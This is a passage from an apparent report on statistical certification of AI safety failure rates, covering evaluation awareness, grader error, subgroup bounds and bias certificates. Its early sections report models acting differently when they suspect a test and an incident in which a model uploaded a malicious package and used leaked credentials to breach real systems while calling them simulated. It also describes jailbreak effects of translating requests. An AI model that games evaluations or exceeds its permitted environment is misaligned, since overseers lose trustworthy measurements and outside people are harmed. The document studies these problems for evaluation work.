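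The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covered one environment, and peralice chose the edit that seemed most revealing. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the added line, so 34% may not be the rate for a model convinced that it is doing real work, and the full effect of awareness could be larger. Still, the contrast between two successive versions is a strong reason not to assume that a gap measured on one model will hold for the next.

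The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model treats a situation as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that outputs a particular marker when it recognises a test. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The researchers point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A tester who writes "you are now live" may therefore do less than intended to stop the model from treating the situation as a test.

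#### Models that do worse in tests

Models that are aware of being tested do not always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Some gaps were large, and the largest were in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

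Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the correct objective or a false one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might, for instance, bypass a restriction that it would respect in use.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. Abdelnabi and Salem likewise note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when real consequences seem absent. A single score for awareness does not show this difference, since two models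 with the same score could err in opposite directions.

If a model fails more often in tests than in use, the upper bound on its failure rate in use is too high. That is inconvenient for the developer but safe for customers, provided that the model can tell when its work is real.

### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described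 its surroundings as simulated.

The investigators showed each piece of the evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgement for only about 1%. Anthropic at first accepted the model's account of what it believed, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

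They also restarted the run just before the model committed to uploading the package, this time with clearer signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. A tester who measured only what the model said would therefore have greatly overestimated the effect of these signs. The model abandoned its original route in every run only when an added line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

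Belief about whether the situation was real does not fully explain the other cases either. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that it was on the real internet, but continued in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the measured failure rate is too low. If it behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, the rate may look too high, and a developer may be tempted to discount the failures. The incidents show that discounting them is dangerous, because a model can make the same mistake in a real setting.

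In tests at the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In simulated replications, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the incident, advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. A grader deciding on a certificate should therefore count such a trial as a failure.

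Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. This was an ordinary gap in coverage, and the company has since added such a test. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

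### Making tests harder to recognise

The GPT-5.2 figures suggest that replaying real conversations is the most promising remedy for chatbots. It works less well for rare and serious behaviour, because real traffic seldom contains situations that could lead a model to sabotage something or blackmail someone. Testers have to invent these situations, and invented ones are easier to recognise as tests.

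Rewriting test scenarios makes models only a little less likely to recognise them as tests. Longterm Wiki describes work by the researcher Igor Ivanov in which models gave scheming scenarios a 90% to 98% probability of being tests, and still gave 80% to 90% after the scenarios were rewritten. Adding detail may be the wrong approach. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Those instructions are easy to delete, so testers should probably do that first. But according to the same paper, monitoring a model's output misses any awareness that the model acts on without stating, so an absence of mentions is weak evidence that a rewrite has succeeded.

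### Measuring the gap and widening the bound

Hsu and Arnesen's team at OpenAI has started to track how models' behaviour in tests differs from their behaviour in real use. This is the most convincing check because it compares the two directly, but it needs data from real use. Before release, testers have to estimate the difference by changing the prompt or, if they have access to the model's internals, by steering.

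A company that can't remove the gap can allow for it in the certificate. Let s be the share of failures that would occur in real use but that recognition of the test prevents. The failure rate in the test is then (1 − s) times the rate in use, which gives:

upper bound in use = upper bound in the test / (1 − s)

Suppose the support company builds a positive control, a chatbot that sometimes encourages self-harm. It runs the control on 1,000 test conversations and finds 10 failures. It then runs 1,000 more with the chatbot's awareness of being tested suppressed, and finds 40. Recognising the test seems to prevent 30 of every 40 failures, so s is 75%. Dividing the bound by 1 − s, or 0.25, multiplies it by four. The 3,000 conversations with the real chatbot, none of which contained a failure, now support a failure rate in use below 0.40% instead of 0.10%.

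However, ten and 40 are small counts. A 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about two to eight, so a cautious company would multiply by eight and claim a rate below 0.80%. To claim a rate below 0.1% again, it would need about 24,000 clean conversations instead of 2,995. It could also claim only 92.5% confidence, because the original bound has a 5% chance of being too low and the factor of eight has a further 2.5% chance.

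The calculation assumes that recognising a test affects the real chatbot no more than it affects the control. If the real chatbot suppressed 99% of its failures in tests, the 3,000 clean conversations would give an upper bound of 10%. If it suppressed all of them, no number of clean conversations would support any bound. The size of the effect can change quickly between models. In peralice's figures, the added line divided the cheating rate by about 1.1 for Fable 5.1 and by about 4.9 for Fable 5.2.

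A certificate that uses this correction should state the value of s and the experiment behind it, so that a regulator can challenge them. If recognising a test makes the model fail more often, as in Hsu and Arnesen's tests, the company can leave the bound unchanged. After release, the company can replace the assumed gap with a measured one by grading a random sample of live conversations as it graded the test.

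## Whether graders count failures correctly

Failures that the grader misses never enter the count, so a test's upper bound applies to flagged conversations and not to harmful ones.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless trials it passes. Measuring either requires a reference for which trials are real failures, usually the judgement of human experts.

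Suppose the chatbot encourages self-harm in 0.1% of conversations, and the company replaces its clinicians with a language model that grades with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. In 100,000 conversations there are 100 real failures, and the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,900 harmless conversations, or about 500. It therefore flags about 0.58% of all conversations, nearly six times the true failure rate, and only about one in seven flagged conversations is a real failure.

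False flags are easier to handle than missed failures, because a test of 3,000 conversations would produce about 17 flags and clinicians could read them all in a day. Missed failures would still weaken the result, even if the clinicians rejected every flag. If p is the true failure rate, each conversation had a probability of 0.8p of producing a confirmed failure. With no confirmed failures in 3,000 conversations, the upper bound on 0.8p is 0.10%, so the upper bound on p is about 0.125%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,740 conversations instead of 2,995.

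A grader that raises no flags is suspect. With a specificity of 99.5%, it should wrongly flag about 15 of 3,000 harmless conversations, and the chance that it flags none is about three in ten million. Either its specificity is much higher than the company thinks, or it rarely flags anything, including real failures.

Some graders miss far more than one failure in five. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated graders with the majority view of human labellers on 596 model outputs. A purpose-built classifier flagged 97% of the harmful outputs, while three small general-purpose language models flagged 65%, 17% and 6%. With the grader that flagged 6%, 3,000 conversations without a confirmed failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.7%.

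### Recovering the true rate

If nobody can recheck every flag, the company can correct the flagged rate for both kinds of error:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.005795 + 0.995 − 1) / 0.795 gives back 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as graders.

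The formula is sensitive to small errors in the grader's estimated specificity when failures are rare. If the specificity is 99.6%, the same flagged rate implies a true rate of 0.23%. If it is 99.4%, the formula gives a negative rate. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate an interval that accounts for sampling error in both the human-labelled sample and the test. They tried it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and used human votes on a tenth of the data to correct a language model's judgements on the rest. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time for all six models, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

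*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to certificates. Its method converts the permitted failure rate into a permitted flagged rate, then lowers that rate to allow for chance in the test and uncertainty about the grader. For the support chatbot, a permitted failure rate of 0.1% becomes a permitted flagged rate of 0.58% before that allowance. But a chatbot that never failed would still have a flagged rate of 0.50%, so the company would have to know the grader's specificity very precisely to distinguish the two rates. By the paper's formula, if clinicians graded about 21,000 harmless conversations to measure the specificity, a chatbot that never failed would still have only an even chance of passing, however many more conversations the machine graded. Clinicians could certify the same chatbot without the machine by grading 2,995 conversations themselves.

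Machine grading helps more when failures are common. Feng and colleagues ran their simulations with a permitted failure rate of 25%, and they warn that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which corrected machine grades give a more precise estimate than the same number of human grades used directly. To meet this condition at a failure rate of 0.1%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 99.9% on both. For a rare behaviour, it is usually better to have the machine flag suspicious conversations and people check every flag, so that the machine's sensitivity is the only remaining concern.

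### Measuring sensitivity when failures are rare

The grader's 80% sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the grader flagged 16 of 20 known failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 56%. Allowing for this while keeping 95% confidence overall raises the bound from 0.125% to about 0.22%. If the grader had flagged 160 of 200 known failures, the bound would be about 0.17%.

Known failures are hard to collect. At a failure rate of 0.1%, clinicians would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 20 failures. They can't save time by reading only the conversations the grader flagged, because those contain only the failures it caught.

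The study closest to the support chatbot case measured a grader's sensitivity on common failures. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the grader in VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Language models played ten kinds of user in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human help. Of their 1,350 ratings, 24% were "High Potential for Harm", the worst rating available.

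Four language models then graded the same conversations with the same rubric. When most of the clinicians gave the worst rating, the models also gave it in 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Each model gave nearly the same ratings when it repeated the task, so running a grader several times would catch few of the failures it missed the first time.

These percentages combine all five aspects, and many of the worst ratings were for omissions, such as not asking whether the user had suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o, one of the models, flagged only two conversations in which the chatbot shared information about suicide methods. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often the grader catches the most dangerous replies. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an earlier version of the grader never used the rating "Actively Damaging", which clinicians gave to 7% of chatbot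 behaviour.

### Planted failures

Testers can also write failures and insert them into harmless transcripts. This tests the grader alone, unlike a positive control, which tests the whole search. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 correct runs by agents and scripts in a simulated health-records system. Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs with one error each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six language models graded the correct and faulty versions separately.

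A grader that flags every run has perfect sensitivity, so its false-positive rate matters too. When the graders were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. With the full record of each run, they caught 84% of the errors on average. They caught 99% of wrong units but only 49% of reported values that contradicted the patient's record. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the grader had identified such a contradiction but still passed the run. Clearer instructions might prevent such misses.

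The graders tended to make the same mistakes, which limited the benefit of using several. A majority vote of the six graders caught 87% of the errors. Adding a simple rule-based checker, which looks for things like a missing laboratory test, raised this to 97%.

Planted failures are useful for exposing a weak grader, since one that misses an obvious overdose will probably miss subtler mistakes too. They are much less useful for estimating the sensitivity a certificate should state, because the 84% depends on the mix of errors Ghafouri chose to plant. If real agents mostly misreported values, the same graders would catch only about half of their errors.

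Real failures may also look different from planted ones. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested statistical monitors that check an agent's steps for anything unusual. They caught many planted failures, such as endless loops, but without recalibration they ranked runs that had failed naturally no higher than healthy ones. These monitors are much simpler than a language model, and Dubey had few natural failures to work with. For example, one study was planned around at least ten invented facts but found two in 55 runs. Dubey also tested a language model as a grader and found that it detected 55% of failures, while an earlier part of the analysis had assumed 90%.

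One precaution is to use planted failures to improve the grader and natural ones to evaluate it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) added artificial violations during development because its natural transcripts contained few clear ones, but excluded the artificial ones from the final evaluation.

### Combining machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a large machine-graded sample and a small random sample that people have graded as well. It takes the machine's flagged rate on the large sample and corrects it by the difference between human and machine on the small one:

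estimated rate = flagged rate in the large sample + (human failure rate − flagged rate in the small sample)

Suppose the grader flags 0.58% of 100,000 support conversations. Clinicians grade another 2,000 and find two failures (0.10%), while the grader flags 12 of the same 2,000 (0.60%). The grader therefore overcounts by 0.50 percentage points in this sample, and subtracting that from 0.58% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.08%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, this method gives the right answer on average even if the grader is biased.

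But adding the machine grades makes the estimate in this example less precise. By the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), its standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for the clinicians' 2,000 grades alone. A refined version of the method gives the machine grades less weight when they are unhelpful. With the best weight, the interval here is about 6% narrower than with human grades alone. If the chatbot failed in 10% of conversations, the interval would be almost half as wide.

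An interval can also be too narrow when failures are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which extends this approach by choosing the items people should label, reports that on one dataset of rare events its intervals missed the true value much more often than they should. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. The best version of the method had up to about 30% less mean squared error than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The method accepts some bias to achieve this, so a certifier would have to check that the bias could not push the upper bound on the failure rate below the true rate.

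The human-graded sample must also have the same failure rate as the test. If the company used a sample in which half the conversations were failures, the grader's misses would make the correction too large, and prediction-powered inference would estimate a failure rate of about 10% instead of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this problem because it needs only the grader's sensitivity and specificity from that sample.

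However, a grader's error rates may change from one model to the next. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one grader mark two models' answers to biology questions. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them can make the worse model look better. Error rates can also change with the style of the outputs. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), restyling the same outputs raised the share of harmful ones that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points.

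Attacks make grading even harder because they can produce garbled replies unlike the ones developers used to validate the grader. In adversarial tests, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated graders did only slightly better than chance on average. The support company should therefore remeasure its grader's sensitivity for each new version of the chatbot. It could also keep checking after release. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels content in bulk while trained reviewers grade validation samples to track its errors.

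### When the definition changes the rate

A broader definition of harm produces a higher measured failure rate, even if the grader applies the definition perfectly. In the VERA-MH conversations, GPT-4o judged that the chatbot had failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in 50% of cases, and that it had shared information about suicide methods in 2.2%. A company could report either figure as its rate of harmful responses to suicide risk.

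*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight published graders to the same outputs from two small Llama models, each attacked with 520 harmful requests. For Llama-3, one grader counted 1.9% of the attacks as successful and another counted 7.7%, while a human labeller counted 5.0%. The first grader rated Llama-3 safer than Llama-2 and the second rated it less safe, although the human labels showed little difference between the two models.

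The graders' results differed partly because they used different definitions of harm. The grader with the higher figure has no category for misinformation, and some graders accept an obviously absurd fake news story as parody. The grader with the higher figure also wrongly flagged many refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. The failure rate also depended on the cut-off. When a grader scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as failures and 1.3% if only 5s did. A developer who chose the cut-off after seeing the scores could pick the more convenient rate.

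Many researchers leave the definition of harm to whatever grader they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that five had developed their own definition, while 23 gave none.

Graders can also disagree when they share a written rubric. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians had trained on the same rubric but disagreed on about a quarter of ratings. In the most common disagreement, one clinician saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm. A certificate should therefore state how the graders resolve disagreements. Counting a conversation as a failure if any clinician objects gives a higher failure rate than requiring a majority. It also changes which conversations count as failures when measuring an automated grader's sensitivity.

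Two certificates that define failure differently cannot be compared, even if both give a failure rate below 0.1%. If the developers have kept their transcripts, an auditor can regrade both sets with one rubric and one cut-off. The auditor would still have to measure the grader's errors separately for each model, because a grader that makes different errors on two systems can create a false difference between them, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out.

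## Whether a pooled result holds for every subgroup

The support chatbot's certificate gives one failure rate for all customers, and that average can be low even if the chatbot fails often for some of them. If 150 of the 3,000 clean conversations were in Welsh, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2% for Welsh conversations alone, compared with 0.10% for all conversations pooled.

The pooled claim can be correct even when one subgroup's failure rate is well above the certified limit. Suppose Welsh speakers account for 5% of conversations, and the chatbot fails in 1% of theirs and in no others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.05%. With 100,000 trials, the company would see about 50 failures and could still certify that the chatbot fails less than 0.1% of the time, although the rate for Welsh speakers is ten times that limit.

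Suppose the 3,000 conversations cover 20 languages, with 150 clean conversations in each. If the company wants a separate bound for each language and 95% confidence that all 20 are right, it has to correct for the number of tests, and each bound rises to about 3.9%. Lowering every bound to 0.1% takes 5,989 clean conversations per language, or about 120,000 in total.

If the company publishes a single claim for all 20 languages, and only when every language passes, 2,995 clean conversations per language are enough, or 59,900 in total. But the company would not get the certificate if the chatbot failed even once in any language, so a chatbot that fails once in 20,000 conversations, a twentieth of the permitted rate, would have only a 5% chance of passing.

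### Choosing and sampling the groups

The company should list its subgroups before it sees any results. Otherwise it could merge a language that had two failures into a larger group that had none. A certificate can't cover every conceivable subgroup, because the conversations in which the chatbot fails are a group with a failure rate of 100%. Listing groups in advance therefore adds the assumption that any badly served group is on the list or closely matches one that is.

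Lists of subgroups based on what customers say about themselves may miss groups defined by dialect. A customer's dialect appears in their messages even if their account details don't record it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares the effect of a user's dialect with that of a stated identity. It cites a 2024 Nature paper by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect.

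Combining characteristics quickly produces too many groups to test separately. Twenty languages, five age bands, two sexes and ten topics make 2,000 combinations. Bounding the behaviour's rate at 0.1% in each group requires a set of conversations from that group in which the behaviour never appears. The number needed per group rises only from 5,989 for the twenty languages alone to 10,592 for all 2,000 combinations, but the total rises to about 21 million.

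Random sampling also provides very few trials for small groups. If 1% of customers write in Swahili, the company would have to draw about 300,000 conversations at random to get 2,995 in Swahili. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a set number from each group. To estimate the overall failure rate, the company then multiplies each group's rate by that group's share of real traffic and adds up the results:

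overall rate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + Wₖrₖ

Suppose 80% of traffic is in English and 19 other languages have about 1% each. The company tests 150 conversations in every language and finds three failures, all in Swahili. The raw failure rate is 0.1%, but the estimated rate is 2% for Swahili and about 0.02% overall once each language is weighted by its share of traffic. This weighting assumes the company knows those shares and has assigned conversations to the right groups. The shares could change as soon as it starts serving another country.

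Sampling each language equally also weakens the overall claim. If none of the 3,000 conversations showed a failure, the company could claim only that the overall rate is below about 1.6%, because just 150 of them are in English, which makes up most of the traffic. It may be better to draw 3,000 conversations at random for the overall claim, then add about 2,250 to bring each small language up to 150. If none of these showed a failure, the overall bound would stay at 0.10%, and the bound for each small language would be about 2% before any correction.

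### Borrowing evidence from other groups

A company can also get a tighter bound for a small group by assuming the group resembles the others. For example, it could assume that no language has more than five times the overall failure rate. The 3,000 clean conversations would then support a bound of 0.5% for every language, including those with few trials.

Studies of language models give mixed evidence on whether a factor of five is enough. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two early results on low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that these languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, even when users had no harmful intent. A factor of five would cover that difference. But Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe English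 requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that models are consistently more vulnerable in low-resource languages. However, the largest recent comparison, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found many exceptions. It tested 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model with particular sampling settings. Each configuration received 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages and gave ten replies to every request, for a total of 1.9 million replies.

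Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which together failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. The 22 configurations represent far fewer models, because most models appear with several settings. But *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) also found that English was the safest language for open models and one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. A company therefore can't assume that its English results are the best or worst case.

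Zhang and colleagues use a statistical model that shares information between languages without assuming the same order of safety for every AI model. It gives the probability of a safe reply as

σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts any number into a probability. θ is the AI model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty of that request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. Results in English and Thai help estimate θ and β, which then help predict results in Bengali.

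When the researchers withheld all the results for one language, the statistical model still ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Predictions based on each language's past failure rate did no better than chance in that test. For an unfamiliar family of AI models, though, looking up how other models had handled the same request in the same language worked slightly better than the statistical model.

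This sharing relies on the assumption that most values of τ are close to zero. The researchers choose 40 requests that seem about equally difficult in every language and use them to put the languages on a common scale. Where data are scarce, the method pulls estimates towards the general pattern, so it could understate the risk in an unusually bad language. Its predicted probabilities of a safe reply were typically off by about 14 percentage points, which is far too imprecise to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The method would be more useful for deciding which languages need extra testing.

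Existing test sets are also too small for that threshold. *IndicSafe* (2026) tests each model with 6,000 prompts across 12 South Asian languages, an average of 500 per language. Across ten models, 18.7% of the replies were unsafe. Even if a model had no failures in one language, the upper bound on its failure rate there would be about 0.6%.

### When the test or grader works less well in some languages

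A difference in results between languages can come from translation errors in the test. In Zhang and colleagues' study, native speakers checked 945 requests translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems or worse in 106. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A model's answer to that request is not evidence of whether it helps car thieves, however the grader marks it.

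Accurate translations can also change what a test measures. Native speakers examined 30 accurately translated requests that were unusually difficult in their language and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some requests referred to things specific to the United States, such as the FBI. The support company should therefore have native speakers write scenarios about self-harm in each language instead of translating one English set.

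A model might also appear safe because it didn't understand the request. The researchers checked this for Grok and classified only 2.2% of its replies as incomprehension. After they corrected for these, Grok's failure rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in the low-resource languages.

Graders can also work better in one language than another. Zhang and colleagues compared their automated grader with human evaluators using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.96 in English and was 0.80 to 0.83 across all ten languages. The main comparison used only 30 replies per language, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for six of the ten languages, so the grader's sensitivity in any one language is very uncertain.

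Developers of automated moderation now report that their tools cover as many as 119 languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. But much of the multilingual training data is machine-translated English, and independent tests have found weaknesses. One recent test of hate-speech detection in Southeast Asian languages found that accuracy was lowest in Tagalog.

Suppose the support company's grader catches 95% of failures in English and 50% in Welsh. The 150 clean Welsh conversations then support a bound of about 4% on the failure rate, rather than 2%. The grader could also make English look worse than Welsh when the reverse is true. If the true failure rates were 0.2% in English and 0.3% in Welsh, it would catch failures in 0.19% of English conversations and 0.15% of Welsh ones. To measure how many failures the grader catches in each language, the company needs known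 failures in that language, and these are hardest to collect in the languages with the least traffic.

### Calibration within each group

Doctors can check a medical risk model's calibration by comparing the probability it gives each patient with what happens later. A chatbot normally gives no probability that it will fail, but the company can still check two other sets of numbers for each group.

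A company's forecast of how often its model fails can be right overall and wrong for subgroups. Suppose the company predicted two failures per 10,000 conversations in every language, and the first 100,000 conversations contained exactly 20. If 80,000 of those conversations were in English and contained eight of the failures, the 20,000 in other languages contained 12. English then had one failure per 10,000 conversations, half the forecast rate, while the other languages together had six per 10,000, three times the forecast rate.

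The other set is the scores from an automated grader or a classifier that detects risky conversations. Of the conversations the classifier scores at 80%, human experts should judge about 80% to be risky, and this should hold in each language.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives a medical example of a model that is well calibrated overall, but whose use harms both men and women. The model predicts the risks of 50 men and 50 women, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 50%.

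| Group | Predicted risk | Patients | True risk | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% | 6 |

The table gives 40 expected cases (exactly 80%) among the 50 patients with a predicted risk of 80%, and ten (exactly 20%) among the other 50. Using the model is also better for the population as a whole than treating everyone or treating no one.

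Yet the doctors treat ten men whose true risk is 40%, below the level that justifies treatment, and leave ten women with a true risk of 60% untreated. Both groups would be better off if the doctors treated all the women and none of the men. A classifier used to decide when the chatbot should hand a conversation to a human could fail in the same way, interrupting customers needlessly in one language and missing emergencies in another.

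#### Calibration for many groups at once

Multicalibration requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate, within a set tolerance, for every group in a large collection. The groups, such as women, people over 60 and Welsh speakers, can overlap. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, trace the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). They explain that it prevents a protected group from being worse off than if nobody used the model. In Hoessly's example, correcting the predictions by sex would change the men's 80% to 40% and the women's 20% to 60%. The doctors would then treat all the women and none of the men.

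Such corrections need enough data at each score within each group. With 20 languages and ten score bands, 3,000 labelled conversations average 15 per combination. If experts judged about half of those 15 to be risky, the margin of error on that share would be roughly 25 percentage points either way.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, say that methods for finding or correcting poorly calibrated groups typically need at least tens of thousands of observations for statistical guarantees, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. They ask an easier question, which is whether any poorly calibrated group exists. To check for underestimated risks, their basic test works as follows:

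1. Split the audit data in two. Use one part to train several models that predict where the original model's errors will be largest.
2. Sort the other part by predicted error, with the largest first.
3. Go through the sorted cases and keep a running total of the actual errors, after allowing for a set tolerance and giving more weight to cases with larger predicted errors. A group with underestimated risks makes the total climb.
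4. Compare the highest total with simulated results for a model whose errors are exactly at the tolerance. If the real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, conclude that a poorly calibrated group exists.

Feng and colleagues used a version of this test to audit a model that predicted whether patients at a San Francisco hospital would die within a year. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and repeated the audit with random samples of 4,000 to 8,000 others. With a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points, their test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. Further analysis showed that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%.

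This test is a good way to look for problems with a classifier's scores, but it is much less useful for certifying that no group has a problem. It assumes good calibration until the data show otherwise, so a negative result may only mean that the sample was too small. If the chatbot has had no failures at all, the test also can't find a group whose failure rate is underestimated, because there are no errors in that direction to add up.

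### Tests that change only the user's identity

Testers can send the same request with different names or identities instead of sampling real groups of users. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) studied how a user's name affected replies across millions of real requests. It used GPT-4o to compare the replies and found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, but the rate reached about 1% in some areas of use on older models. Requests to write a story produced stereotypes more often than any other prompt tested, so the average also hides differences between tasks.

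The grader agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race and ethnicity. It also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. The grader may have missed more of the racial stereotypes, which could explain some of the difference, but OpenAI's published summary doesn't include enough information to tell. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues describe the method in a conference paper, and OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 still includes a fairness evaluation of this kind.

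More recent studies show how much the conclusion depends on what testers compare. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) tested open models as library assistants and looked for differences in wording that would reveal the user's group. It found no systematic difference by race or ethnicity, and the only difference by sex was in the greetings one model used in one setting. But similarly worded answers may not be equally helpful. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of career advice, points out that models can answer everyone and still vary their tone or confidence between users.

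Testers also need to know how much replies vary for unrelated reasons. Changing a name may change the reply, but so may rewording the request. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. If changing "John" to "Amanda" alters the reply no more than a paraphrase does, the difference is weak evidence of bias.

#### Certificates for bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, turn this kind of comparison into a certificate. Their method, LLMCert-B, uses a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. In each trial, it adds the same randomly generated text to the start of every prompt, and an automated detector checks the replies for bias. After 50 trials, the method calculates a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

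The researchers tested nine models that are now old. In one experiment they used 250 pairs of prompts about people's professions, and each pair had a male and a female version. The table compares results for the plain prompts with the average certificate for prompts with added text that mixed parts of known jailbreaks.

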